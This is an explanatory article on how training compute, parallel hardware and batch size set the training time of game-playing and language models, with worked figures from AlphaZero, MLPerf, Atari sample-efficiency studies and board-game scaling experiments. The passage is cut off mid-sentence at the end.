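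Braun's scale isn't FIDE's either, but if the two roughly agree, the same weights can play like a club player or better than any human, depending on search time. The point in training at which a system crosses the human range therefore depends on how long the test lets it search. AlphaZero's tests allowed one second a move, enough to search about 80,000 positions. With only the 800 simulations it used in self-play, it would have needed more than an hour and a half of training to match the best human.

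## Why can more machines make the same training shorter?

AlphaZero's chess run took only nine hours because about 5,000 chips split some five chip-years of work. Adding chips shortens a run only if they can work at the same time, which is much easier when a system is playing games than when it is adjusting its weights.

### Playing games side by side

A machine needs only the rules and a copy of the current network to play a game against itself. It needs nothing from other machines, so twice as many machines produce twice as many games an hour. The moves within a game have to be played in order, so adding machines doesn't make a single game finish sooner. AlphaZero's chess games took about four seconds each, so this limit hardly matters in a nine-hour run.

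The network also has to learn from the games. Suppose DeepMind had used ten times as many chips for self-play but adjusted the weights at the same pace. Each version of the network would have played ten times as many games, but the 700,000 training steps would still have taken nine hours. To finish in half the time, DeepMind would have had to make each step twice as fast or get the same improvement from half as many steps.

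### Sharing out a training step

Training steps have to run one after another, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. But several chips can share the work within a step. Each chip takes part of the batch and calculates a gradient, which lists how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. The chips then average their gradients and adjust the weights. AlphaZero's batches of 4,096 positions were shared among 64 chips, so each chip handled 64 positions per step.

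Developers can split the same batch across more chips to finish it sooner, until the chips spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating them. They can also use extra chips to process a larger batch in the same time. The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient for all the data, as a poll estimates what a whole country thinks. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so the program can safely change the weights more at each step and needs fewer steps. But very large batches waste computation because improving an already good estimate barely helps, just as a poll of a million people is barely more useful than a poll of 100,000.

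McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated where this waste begins. They defined a quantity called the gradient noise scale, which in its simpler form is

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|².

G is the true gradient, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) measures how much the gradients of single examples vary, added up over all the weights. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides this variation by B. When B equals the noise scale, the random error in the gradient is therefore as large as the gradient itself. The best improvement a single step can make is

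improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B).

With a batch one hundredth the size of the noise scale, a training step achieves about 1% of the largest possible improvement, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that. With a batch ten times the noise scale, a step achieves 91%, and doubling the batch raises this only to 95%.

The same reasoning applies to a whole run. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance and E the number of examples processed. S_min is the fewest steps that could be enough, using enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that could be enough, using tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues derived the relation

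(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

and defined the critical batch size, B_crit, as E_min/S_min. Since E is B times S, the relation can also be written as two formulas:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 steps and has a critical batch size of 1,000, so E_min is 10 million examples. Suppose also that a chip processes 100 examples a second and the developer uses one chip for every 100 examples in the batch, so every step takes one second.

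| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Examples processed | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 110,000 | 11 million | 31 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 20 million | 5.6 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 110 million | 3.1 | 306 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion | 2.8 | 2,806 |

Going from one chip to ten makes the run 5.5 times as fast and uses 1.8 times as much compute. Going from ten to 100 makes it only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much compute. Adding more chips can't bring the run below 2.8 hours unless each step gets faster.

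The derivation rests on assumptions that real training doesn't fully meet. It considers only the next step, which may not be the best way to plan a whole run, and it assumes that the developer always chooses the best step size. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory by training networks at many batch sizes on each of several tasks, ranging from recognising digits to playing video games. The trade-off curve fitted most of the results well. The noise scale, which takes little compute to measure, predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten.

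### Harder tasks can use more chips

The critical batch sizes in these experiments ranged from 20, for a small network that learned to reproduce photographs of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the full five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2. The Dota 2 figure is a lower bound because the researchers couldn't afford a full set of runs. Harder tasks generally had larger critical batch sizes, so developers can use the most chips on the tasks that need the most compute. This is why training time has grown much more slowly than compute.

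The critical batch size also typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a run. Extra chips should therefore shorten the later part of training more than the early part, when even a small batch gives a good estimate of which way to move the weights.

In language models, the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to experiments the year before:

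critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47,

where D is the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the run and the batch size is also in tokens. For a run of 1 billion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens and about 2,600 steps. For 100 billion tokens, it gives a batch of about 3.4 million and 29,500 steps. With enough chips, a run on 100 times as much text would therefore need only about 11 times as many steps.

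Better training methods can raise the limit. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, with a different training method, runs of that length reached almost the same final error with batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. The larger batch needed about 5,000 steps instead of about 40,000, so a developer with eight times as many chips could have finished in roughly an eighth of the time with almost no extra compute.

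### AlphaGo Zero's three days

In 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero trained on self-play games for three days and passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. DeepMind didn't report how many machines played the games. *What we don't know*, a page of University of Alberta course notes on the program, lists the number as an open question.

Dan Huang worked it out in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) from figures that DeepMind did publish. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in 72 hours and took about 0.4 seconds per move. Huang assumed an average of 211 moves per game.

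- 4.9 million games × 211 moves = about 1.03 billion moves
- 1.03 billion moves × 0.4 seconds = about 414 million seconds, or 13 years
- 414 million seconds ÷ 72 hours = about 1,600 machines

A single machine could have made only 648,000 moves in 72 hours, or about 3,000 games. The 13 years of play fit into three days because about 1,600 machines were playing at once. With 130 machines, the same games would have taken about 37 days.

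Huang then estimated that the three-day run cost about $3 million, assuming four TPUs per machine, or 6,380 chips in total, and Google's rental rate at the time of $6.50 per TPU per hour. His better-known figure of about $35 million is for a second run, in which DeepMind trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. Since the larger network had twice as many layers, he assumed that each move took twice as long, which meant the 40-day run needed about 1,400 machines. This is close to the number for the three-day run, as we would expect if DeepMind used the same machines for both.

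The assumption of four TPUs per machine is probably wrong. The four-TPU machine in DeepMind's paper is the one AlphaGo Zero used in its matches against AlphaGo Lee. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in its 0.4 seconds per move, or 4,000 a second. AlphaZero, with a network of about the same size, searched 16,000 Go positions a second on four TPUs, or 4,000 per chip. One TPU was therefore probably enough for each self-play game. If so, the three-day run used about 1,600 TPUs and would have cost about $750,000 to rent, and the 40-day run about $9 million.

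The other assumptions matter less. If games averaged 250 moves instead of 211, the estimate would rise to about 1,900 machines. If the machines were sometimes idle, DeepMind needed more of them. Huang left out salaries and the 64 GPUs that adjusted the weights. He also noted that the rental rate probably included a sizable profit for Google, so DeepMind's own costs would have been lower.

### Training the same image classifier faster

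Researchers have also competed to train one fixed network as quickly as possible, usually the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In June 2017, a team at Facebook trained it in an hour on 256 GPUs. In November, a team at the Japanese company Preferred Networks took 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, and in July 2018, a team led by Tencent took 6.6 minutes with 2,048. The first two runs each used 256 GPU-hours and the third used about 225, so the time fell by a factor of nine while the amount of computing hardly changed.

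Larger batches made this possible. The three teams used batches of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 images. When McCandlish and colleagues measured the critical batch size for the same task, they got only about 15,000. They thought the difference came from not using the latest techniques, such as a separate learning rate for each layer of the network.

### MLPerf results for language models

MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, replaced these informal races. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. In June 2025, MLCommons added a test based on Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B (MLCommons, 2025). NVIDIA reported a best time of 10 minutes on 5,120 of its Blackwell GPUs in November 2025. By June 2026, the best time was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, according to NVIDIA.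 The time fell by 29%, but the chip-hours rose from about 850 to about 970.

The results for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China that MLCommons (2026) added to the tests in June 2026, cover a wider range of cluster sizes. The June figures in the table below are from *MLPerf Training v6.0* by the German site Hardwareluxx. They are in minutes, as a comparison with NVIDIA's table shows, although the site labels them as seconds. The November 2026 figures are from Google, NVIDIA (2026) and *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, Rubin is its successor, and Ironwood is Google's seventh-generation TPU.

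| Round | Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GB200 | 512 | 27.6 | 236 |
| June 2026 | GB200 | 2,048 | 7.84 | 268 |
| June 2026 | GB200 | 4,096 | 4.83 | 330 |
| June 2026 | GB200 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 456 |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| November 2026 | Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 |
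| November 2026 | Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 179 |
| November 2026 | Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |
| November 2026 | Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

Up to about a thousand GB300 chips, quadrupling the number of chips made the run about four times as fast, with about the same number of chip-hours. Beyond that, each extra chip helped less. The largest GB200 cluster had 16 times as many chips as the smallest, but it was only about eight times as fast and used nearly twice as many chip-hours. The training times alone aren't enough to tell how much of the lost efficiency came from oversized batches and how much from chips waiting for one another.

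Chip-hours can still fall from one round to the next. In June, training on 8,192 GB300 chips took 2.02 minutes, or 276 chip-hours. Five months later, training on 10,240 of the same chips took 236 chip-hours. Better software is probably the reason, since NVIDIA had credited software with a 1.3-fold speed-up on this model in the three months before the June round.

None of these runs produced a finished model. Hardwareluxx notes that the tests train large language models only part of the way, and MLCommons describes one of the smaller tests as a "representative sliver" of a full run. DeepSeek itself took about two months to train the model on 2,048 chips. NVIDIA's claim in June that large clusters can compress "multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours" therefore goes well beyond what the tests measured.

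The November round also included the first MLPerf test of agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts coding tasks that take many steps and learns from the results. As in AlphaZero's training, some chips generate the attempts while others adjust the weights. Google's system took 18 minutes on 640 chips, and its training chips were waiting less than 3% of the time. Extra chips helped less here than in the DeepSeek test. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took 22.8 minutes with 256 GB200 chips. NVIDIA used four times as many chips, 1,024 of the newer and faster Rubin model, and took 10.4 minutes, a little less than half the time. Part of the reason may be that each attempt is a long series of actions that have to happen in order.

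### What training time is good for

Training time limits how quickly developers can learn from one attempt and try another. NVIDIA gives this as the main reason to shorten runs. If each full run depends on the results of the last, a developer can do at most six a year when runs take two months, or nearly a thousand when they take nine hours.

This limit applies only when the attempts have to happen in order. De Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu (2022) studied AlphaZero-style training for the board game Hive and found that trying every combination of settings could easily take tens of years of training. A developer with enough machines could run those trials side by side, so the constraint would be the number of chips, and the length of each run would hardly matter.

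Training time also shows how quickly a rival could respond to a breakthrough if it has the method and the machines. With AlphaZero's code and 5,000 similar chips, another company could have trained a program stronger than Stockfish in four hours. With 50 chips, it would have needed about 17 days. Renting 20,000 chip-hours at the rate Huang used would have cost about $130,000, so money would have been less of an obstacle in 2018 than getting 5,000 chips at once.

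A short run also leaves little time to notice what a system can do before it becomes much more capable. Someone testing AlphaZero once a day would have found that it couldn't play chess on the first day and that no human could beat it on the second.

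## How many years of human practice does a training run amount to?

In the four hours it took to pass Stockfish, AlphaZero played about 19 million games of chess against itself. Human-equivalent experience expresses practice like this as the time a person would need to get the same amount:

human-equivalent years = number of games × hours per game / hours of practice per year.

For a video game, the playing time is the number of frames (the still images that make up the moving picture) divided by the number of frames per second.

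This measure covers only the amount of practice. Sample efficiency is how well a system performs after a given amount of practice. A program that masters a game in two hours of play is more sample-efficient than one that needs a thousand hours to play equally well, even if a computer takes days to process those two hours.

### AlphaZero's games at a human pace

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero played 44 million games in the full run. It passed Stockfish three sevenths of the way through its training steps, which is about 19 million games if it played at a steady rate. Bratko estimated that it had matched the best human after about 6.9 million games.

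The table converts these counts into years of practice for a person who plays eight hours a day, every day (2,920 hours a year), at three speeds.

| Milestone | Games | Years at 5 minutes a game | Years at 1 hour a game | Years at 5 hours a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the best human | 6.9 million | 200 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Passed Stockfish | 19 million | 540 | 6,500 | 33,000 |
| Full run | 44 million | 1,300 | 15,000 | 75,000 |

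AlphaZero's four hours of training therefore amount to between 540 and 33,000 years of human practice, depending on how long a normal game is. If the person played only two hours a day, every figure would be four times as high. The table also counts each game once, although AlphaZero learned from the moves of both sides.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that AlphaZero's 21 million training games would take a professional 11,500 years, assuming about five games a day. The 21 million is the AlphaZero preprint's count for Go. At five games a day, AlphaZero's 19 million chess games would take about 10,400 years.

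Under any of these assumptions, AlphaZero needed far more practice than a person does. Someone who played one-hour games eight hours a day for ten years would finish about 29,000 games. AlphaZero needed about 240 times as many to match the best human.

Each of AlphaZero's 5,000 chips played about 3,800 games in the four hours. At an hour a game, a person would need 3,800 hours, or 1.3 years of full-time practice, to play that many, so each chip played about 950 times faster. All 5,000 chips added their games to the training of a single network, which brings the total to 6,500 years. People can't play properly at 950 times normal speed, and 5,000 players can't pool their experience in one brain.

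### From Atari to Dota 2

DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games from screen images, trained on 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 925 hours, or 38 days of nonstop play. The professional tester whose scores researchers use for comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

Atari games have very different scoring systems, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

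(program's score − random player's score) / (tester's score − random player's score).

A score of 0 means the program did no better than pressing buttons at random, and 1 means it matched the tester. Ye and colleagues reported a median score of 0.96 for DQN across 26 games. DQN needed more than 450 times as much play as the tester to do about as well on a typical game.

Later projects used much more experience. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players at StarCraft II. DeepMind had trained a group of versions of the program that played against one another, and each version got up to 200 years of play in 14 days. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 after 45,000 years of play over ten months.

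The AlphaStar and OpenAI Five figures are hard to compare. AlphaStar's 200 years covers one agent, which also benefited from the practice its opponents were getting. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years covers the whole project. If OpenAI counted each game once, counting each of the five players on a team separately would make it 225,000 years. Both totals appear to assume nonstop play, so a person who played eight hours a day would need three times as many years.

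### Learning from two hours of play

After DQN, some researchers tried to make programs learn from as little play as the tester had. The standard test is Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so that is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game.

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built in 2021, was the first program to beat the tester on both the mean and the median. It learns a model of the game that predicts what will happen after each action, and it plans by searching through these predictions. Unlike AlphaZero, whose programmers gave it the rules of chess, EfficientZero had to learn how each game works from less than two hours of play.

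Ye and colleagues started from MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that also learns a model and searches with it. With only two hours of play, MuZero's median score was 0.23. They made three changes:

- MuZero's model learned only from game scores and from estimates of which actions and positions were good. EfficientZero's model also had to predict a summary of the next screen, and the training program compared this with the screen that actually appeared. This gave the model hundreds of numbers to learn from after every action, even when the score didn't change.
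- EfficientZero predicted the total points over the next several actions instead of the exact moment of each point. In the tennis-like game Pong, it's easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
- Much of the recorded play came from earlier, weaker versions of the program. EfficientZero therefore used fewer of the points recorded in old games and estimated the rest with a new search by the current version.

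The median score was 1.09 with all three changes. It fell to 0.34 without the screen predictions, 0.55 without the change to how points were predicted, and 0.84 without the correction for old games.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, got similar results with BBF, a program that doesn't learn a model of the game. BBF used a much larger network than DQN and learned from each recorded action many more times. Enlarging the network alone usually makes results worse when there is so little play to learn from, because the network fits its early experience too closely. To prevent this, they partly reset the network's weights at regular intervals during training.

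| Program | Hours of play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 925 | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| MuZero, with limited play | 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF (2023) | 2 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 2 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

The highest mean and median in the table come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which kept the learned model and improved the search. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described it as the state of the art. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that its method had the highest median of the 12 it compared and beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. But the comparison left out EfficientZero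 V2, which has a higher mean and median.

These averages hide large differences between games. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 points and the tester about 30, a human-normalised score of 14. In Private Eye, the tester scored almost 70,000 and EfficientZero scored 97, a normalised score of 0.001. EfficientZero V2 beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games but scored zero in Freeway. A few games like Breakout can raise the mean greatly, so many researchers prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. On that measure, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 1.07 and BBF scored 1.05.

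The tester also sets a fairly low standard, since a score of 1 means matching someone with two hours of practice, who is presumably far below the best players in the world. Programs can now reach that level with about as much play as the tester had, but these results don't show how much more play they would need to match the best human.

### Less play can take more computing

BBF made eight learning updates per action, 32 times as many as DQN, which made one for every four actions. But DQN took 50 million actions and BBF took 100,000, so DQN made 12.5 million updates in total and BBF made 800,000. Each BBF update took more computation because its network was much larger. BBF needed about six hours on one GPU to learn from less than two hours of play.

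Learning more from the same amount of play can take much more compute. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 over the same two hours of play, but used about eight times as much compute. (BBF's 0.84 is lower than its score in the original paper because they used two updates per action instead of eight to save compute.) A single network about as large as the five copies combined took 14 times as much compute as BBF and scored 0.72.

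Methods that use the same amount of play also vary widely in how much computing they use. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that three programs took 17, 27 and 75 hours to learn Breakout on the same type of GPU, each from less than two hours of play.

Human-equivalent experience also leaves out practice inside a program's own model of the game. EfficientZero searched through many predicted futures before each action, but only its actions in the real game count towards its two hours. This is a reasonable way to count if the real game is the scarce resource. It's less reasonable for comparing how programs and people learn, though people also imagine moves they never make.

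When a game takes little compute to simulate, researchers have little reason to limit how much a program plays. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares Atari programs by the hours of GPU time they need and finds that those designed to learn from less play do poorly on this measure, which their developers weren't trying to improve. Researchers still train Atari programs on far more than two hours of play. The main experiments in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) used 200 million frames per game, the same number as DQN.

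### What people already know

A person playing a new video game already knows a lot about the world, such as that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much this knowledge helps. They made a simple game and had people play different versions, some of which disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognize them. Removing some of the visual clues increased the time people needed to finish from about two minutes to more than 20.

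If prior knowledge gave the Atari tester the same tenfold advantage, two hours of practice would equal about 20 hours for a player without that knowledge. DQN's 925 hours would still be 46 times as much. But the advantage may be larger than tenfold, because the people in the experiment still understood what a game is and knew to look for a goal.

Chess players also benefit from other people's experience. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most common human openings, each played more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 by itself and played them frequently during training. A human beginner can learn the same openings, which were developed over generations of play, from a book or a teacher. Comparing AlphaZero's games with one person's games leaves out the earlier games that person's teachers learned from.

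AlphaZero needed 2,400 years of practice to match the best human at chess, but it started with only the rules. A program that started with human games or some general knowledge of strategy might need much less. The figure therefore doesn't show that people learn chess thousands of times more efficiently than AlphaZero did.

### How much a language model reads

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so the nearest equivalent of practice is reading. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day would need about a million years to read that much.

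Over 70 years, the same person would read about 770 million words, or roughly a billion tokens. The model therefore trained on about 15,000 lifetimes' worth of text. This estimate is less sensitive to the assumed pace than AlphaZero's, since few people read more than a few times faster than 250 words a minute. It does depend heavily on the assumed hours a day; for example, someone who read for eight hours a day would need a quarter of a million years.

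Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has something like teachers, because its training text includes textbooks, explanations and worked examples. But reading time leaves out what people learn by talking, looking at things and trying to do them. Children learn to hold a conversation this way before they can read.

The model's reading also covers thousands of subjects, whereas a person who becomes an expert reads mainly about one. If one in every 10,000 tokens the model read was about tax law, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, or about one and a half lifetimes of reading. A tax lawyer spends only part of a lifetime reading about tax law, so the model would still have read more about it, but nowhere near 15,000 times more. Calculating the real ratio for a particular skill requires knowing how much of the training text is relevant to it.

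### When practice can't be simulated

The amount of human-equivalent experience a program needs matters little to a developer who can simulate practice quickly. DeepMind could give AlphaZero thousands of years of chess practice in an afternoon, so it had no pressing need to make the program learn from fewer games.

The amount of practice matters much more when it has to happen in the real world, where a system can't speed up its surroundings. If every game had taken an hour, each of AlphaZero's chips would have needed 3,800 hours, or more than five months without a break, to play its share. DeepMind could then have shortened the training only by using more chips or by making the program learn from fewer games.

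Robots often face this limit. Wang and colleagues cite a system that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes in a robotic hand. At ten interactions a second, this would take one real hand about 116 days of nonstop work, or 100 hands a little over a day. But robotic hands cost money and wear out, and someone has to pick up the objects they drop. The 100,000 interactions allowed in the Atari test would take one hand less than three hours.

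Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by simulating the robot and its surroundings, but Wang and colleagues note that a good simulator of everyday housework could be hard to build. They tested EfficientZero V2 on 20 simulated control tasks in which the program received only images as input, with 100,000 or 200,000 interactions per task. It scored 726 on average, compared with 499 for DreamerV3, a widely used program that also learns a model of its surroundings. These results don't show that the program would learn as quickly on a real robot.

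In medicine, running more copies of a system can help, since many patients can receive a treatment at the same time. But if the effects take six months to appear, a system that learns from the results has to wait six months, however many chips it has. A developer could train it on past patients' records instead, though Schwarzer and colleagues point out that a system trained only on existing records may cope badly with situations the records don't cover.

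## How many times more compute separates a novice from a champion?

The width of the human range is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute between its two ends. Suppose a program needs 10^18 FLOP of training to play like a novice and 10^21 FLOP to beat the champion. The range is then three OOMs wide, however long the training takes. Forecasters can combine the width with the growth rate of training compute to estimate how many years AI will take to cross the range, as the next section does.

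Few studies have trained programs to both ends of a human range and compared their compute. Most measure a slope instead, the number of Elo points a program gains per OOM. The width is then

width = Elo points between the two ends / Elo points gained per OOM.

If each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute added 500 Elo points, the chess range from 800 to 2882 Elo would span 4.2 OOMs, a factor of about 15,000. At 1,000 points per OOM, it would span 2.1 OOMs, a factor of about 120.

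### One training run or many

A researcher can measure the slope on a within-run curve, which follows one network through its training, or on a frontier curve, which is usually much less steep. To get the frontier curve, the researcher trains many networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and records the best rating at each total amount of compute.

The reason is easiest to see with three imaginary networks:

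| Network | Compute to reach novice level | Compute to reach champion level |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 unit | Never reaches it |
| Medium | 4 units | 60 units |
| Large | 15 units | 40 units |

The large network goes from novice to champion as its compute grows from 15 units to 40, a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 OOMs. But a developer who only wanted a novice-level program would train the small network for one unit. A champion takes at least 40 units, so the gap along the frontier is a factor of 40, or 1.6 OOMs. A large network needs more compute to reach novice level because every move it makes in self-play takes more arithmetic.

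If a run reaches champion level with the least compute of any run, its width can't be greater than the frontier's, because no run reaches novice level with less compute than the frontier does.

A developer with ten times the budget would train a larger network for longer, so the frontier curve shows what the extra money could buy. The within-run curve shows how much a system might improve between two tests during the same training run.

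### 500 Elo per OOM in Hex

The most thorough measurement of a frontier in a board game comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which uses Hex because it is simple to program and works on a board of any size. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He varied the length of the runs, up to about 10^17 FLOP on the largest board. He saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pair. The training took only about 500 GPU-hours.

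Jones anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, by setting its rating to zero. His best networks played as well as MoHex.

Within each run, skill followed an S-shaped curve, staying near random play at first, then rising, then levelling off at a height that depended on the network. The best results at each level of compute formed a frontier with the same general shape on every board. The frontier gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute in its rising part. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's training compute would win about two thirds of the games.

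On the curves Jones fitted, the frontier takes about 0.5 OOMs of compute to go from random to perfect play on a 3×3 board and about 3.6 OOMs on a 9×9 board. The slope of Elo against compute was the same on every board, but a bigger board leaves more room between a random player and a perfect one, about 2,000 Elo points on 9×9. Each extra row and column also multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

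Before the experiment, Jones didn't know whether skill would jump at some level of compute, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea. He found no such jumps, but noted that this could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

Paul Christiano suggested a toy model that gives the same two-thirds result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent therefore wins two thirds of the time. Jones speculated that training might give each player a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins. But he thought the match could also be a coincidence.

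Elo can mislead when strength isn't transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to another. Jones checked for this by rating every network only on its games against a single top player. The results were noisier, and the slope was 600 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 510, so the rating method alone makes the slope uncertain by perhaps a fifth.

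The 3.6 orders of magnitude on a 9×9 board run from random play to perfect play. No people took part in these experiments, so the human range is some unknown part of that.

### 220 Elo per OOM in Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did similar experiments with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and must rotate a quarter of the board after each move.

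They described results with a number γ for each player's strength, where a player's expected score against an opponent is its share of their combined strength. A player with γ = 3 would take 75% of the points against a player with γ = 1. Elo is the same information on a logarithmic scale:

Elo = 400 × log10(γ).

If playing strength γ is proportional to C^α, where C is compute, then each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 × α Elo points. Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 for both games they studied, which is 220 points. They calculated that Jones's results for Hex correspond to an α of about 1.3, or 520 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute would therefore win 59% of the points in Connect Four and 71% in Hex.

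They couldn't explain the gap. It might come from differences in the games or the networks, since they changed only the number of neurons per layer, while Jones also changed the number of layers. They also chose not to tune their settings for each game, and poor settings can change the slope.

AlphaZero's chess run gives a reason to doubt that such a shallow slope could hold across a whole human range. AlphaZero matched the best human after about 7,500 chip-hours. If chess programs gained only 220 points per OOM, the range from 800 to 2882 would span 9.5 OOMs, and a program would reach beginner level with one three-billionth of that compute. That would be about a hundredth of a second on one chip, a quarter of the time AlphaZero took to choose a move in self-play.

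A smaller network could play more games with this budget. Jones found a small network that could master 9×9 Hex, and it needs about 4,000 times less arithmetic per position than a typical Go network. But even a chess network that needed so little arithmetic could play only about ten games, almost certainly too few to get from random moves to human beginner level. With Jones's slope of 500, the budget for beginner level would be a much more believable half hour or so on one chip, enough for about 500 games even with AlphaZero's full-sized network.

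### Choosing the size of the network

Neumann and Gros also measured how large a network should be for a given budget. They trained every network for the same 10,000 steps, which was long enough that compute no longer limited its skill, and found that strength grew as the 0.88 power of the number of weights in Connect Four and the 0.87 power in Pentago. Dividing the compute exponent by the size exponent gives the best way to spend a growing budget:

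best network size is proportional to C^0.63.

A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more or longer games.

Each run was on the frontier at only one stage. Before that stage, a smaller network would have been stronger for the same compute, and after it, a larger one would have been. Networks kept improving significantly past that stage, so a developer watching a single run could easily continue it for too long. Developers who want the strongest player for a fixed training budget should stop training well before the network stops improving.

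By this formula, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used on them. But DeepMind had reason to prefer small networks, since a larger network can examine fewer positions in the time allowed for a move. The formula comes from much simpler games and a different type of network, and Neumann and Gros said it might not carry over to Go or chess.

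### Games in which larger networks got worse

Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that the power law between network size and strength breaks down in two other games, checkers and Oware (a board game in which players move and capture seeds). Strength rose steadily with network size up to a point, and then larger networks played worse.

Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger, so these networks hadn't reached perfect play. The likely cause is how these games end. In Connect Four and Pentago, players add pieces to the board and the number of possible positions keeps growing. In checkers and Oware, players remove pieces, so different games often end in the same few positions, which appear very often in the training data.

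The larger Oware networks predicted the results of these late positions better than smaller ones, but they were worse at the early positions, where good moves matter most. A nearly empty board is easy to search to the end, so knowing it well adds little. During training, the largest network's predictions for early positions improved and then deteriorated, while its predictions for late positions kept improving. The researchers proposed that the network forgot what it had learned about openings. They couldn't prove this, and removing the late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem.

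A frontier can't fall as compute grows, because a developer with a bigger budget can always train the smaller network, but it can go flat. If it went flat below champion level, the width of the human range in compute would be undefined until someone improved the method. Chess and Go seem less likely to have this problem because their games can end in far more positions.

### AlphaGo Zero's steep learning curve

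Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on effective compute, used AlphaGo Zero's three-day run to estimate how fast a program might move through the upper part of the human range in Go. He read from the published graph that the program was at about 2400 Elo after 15 hours, which he equated with the thousandth-best human, and about 4000 Elo after 40 hours, somewhat above the best human.

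If DeepMind used the same machines throughout, compute grew in proportion to the hours:

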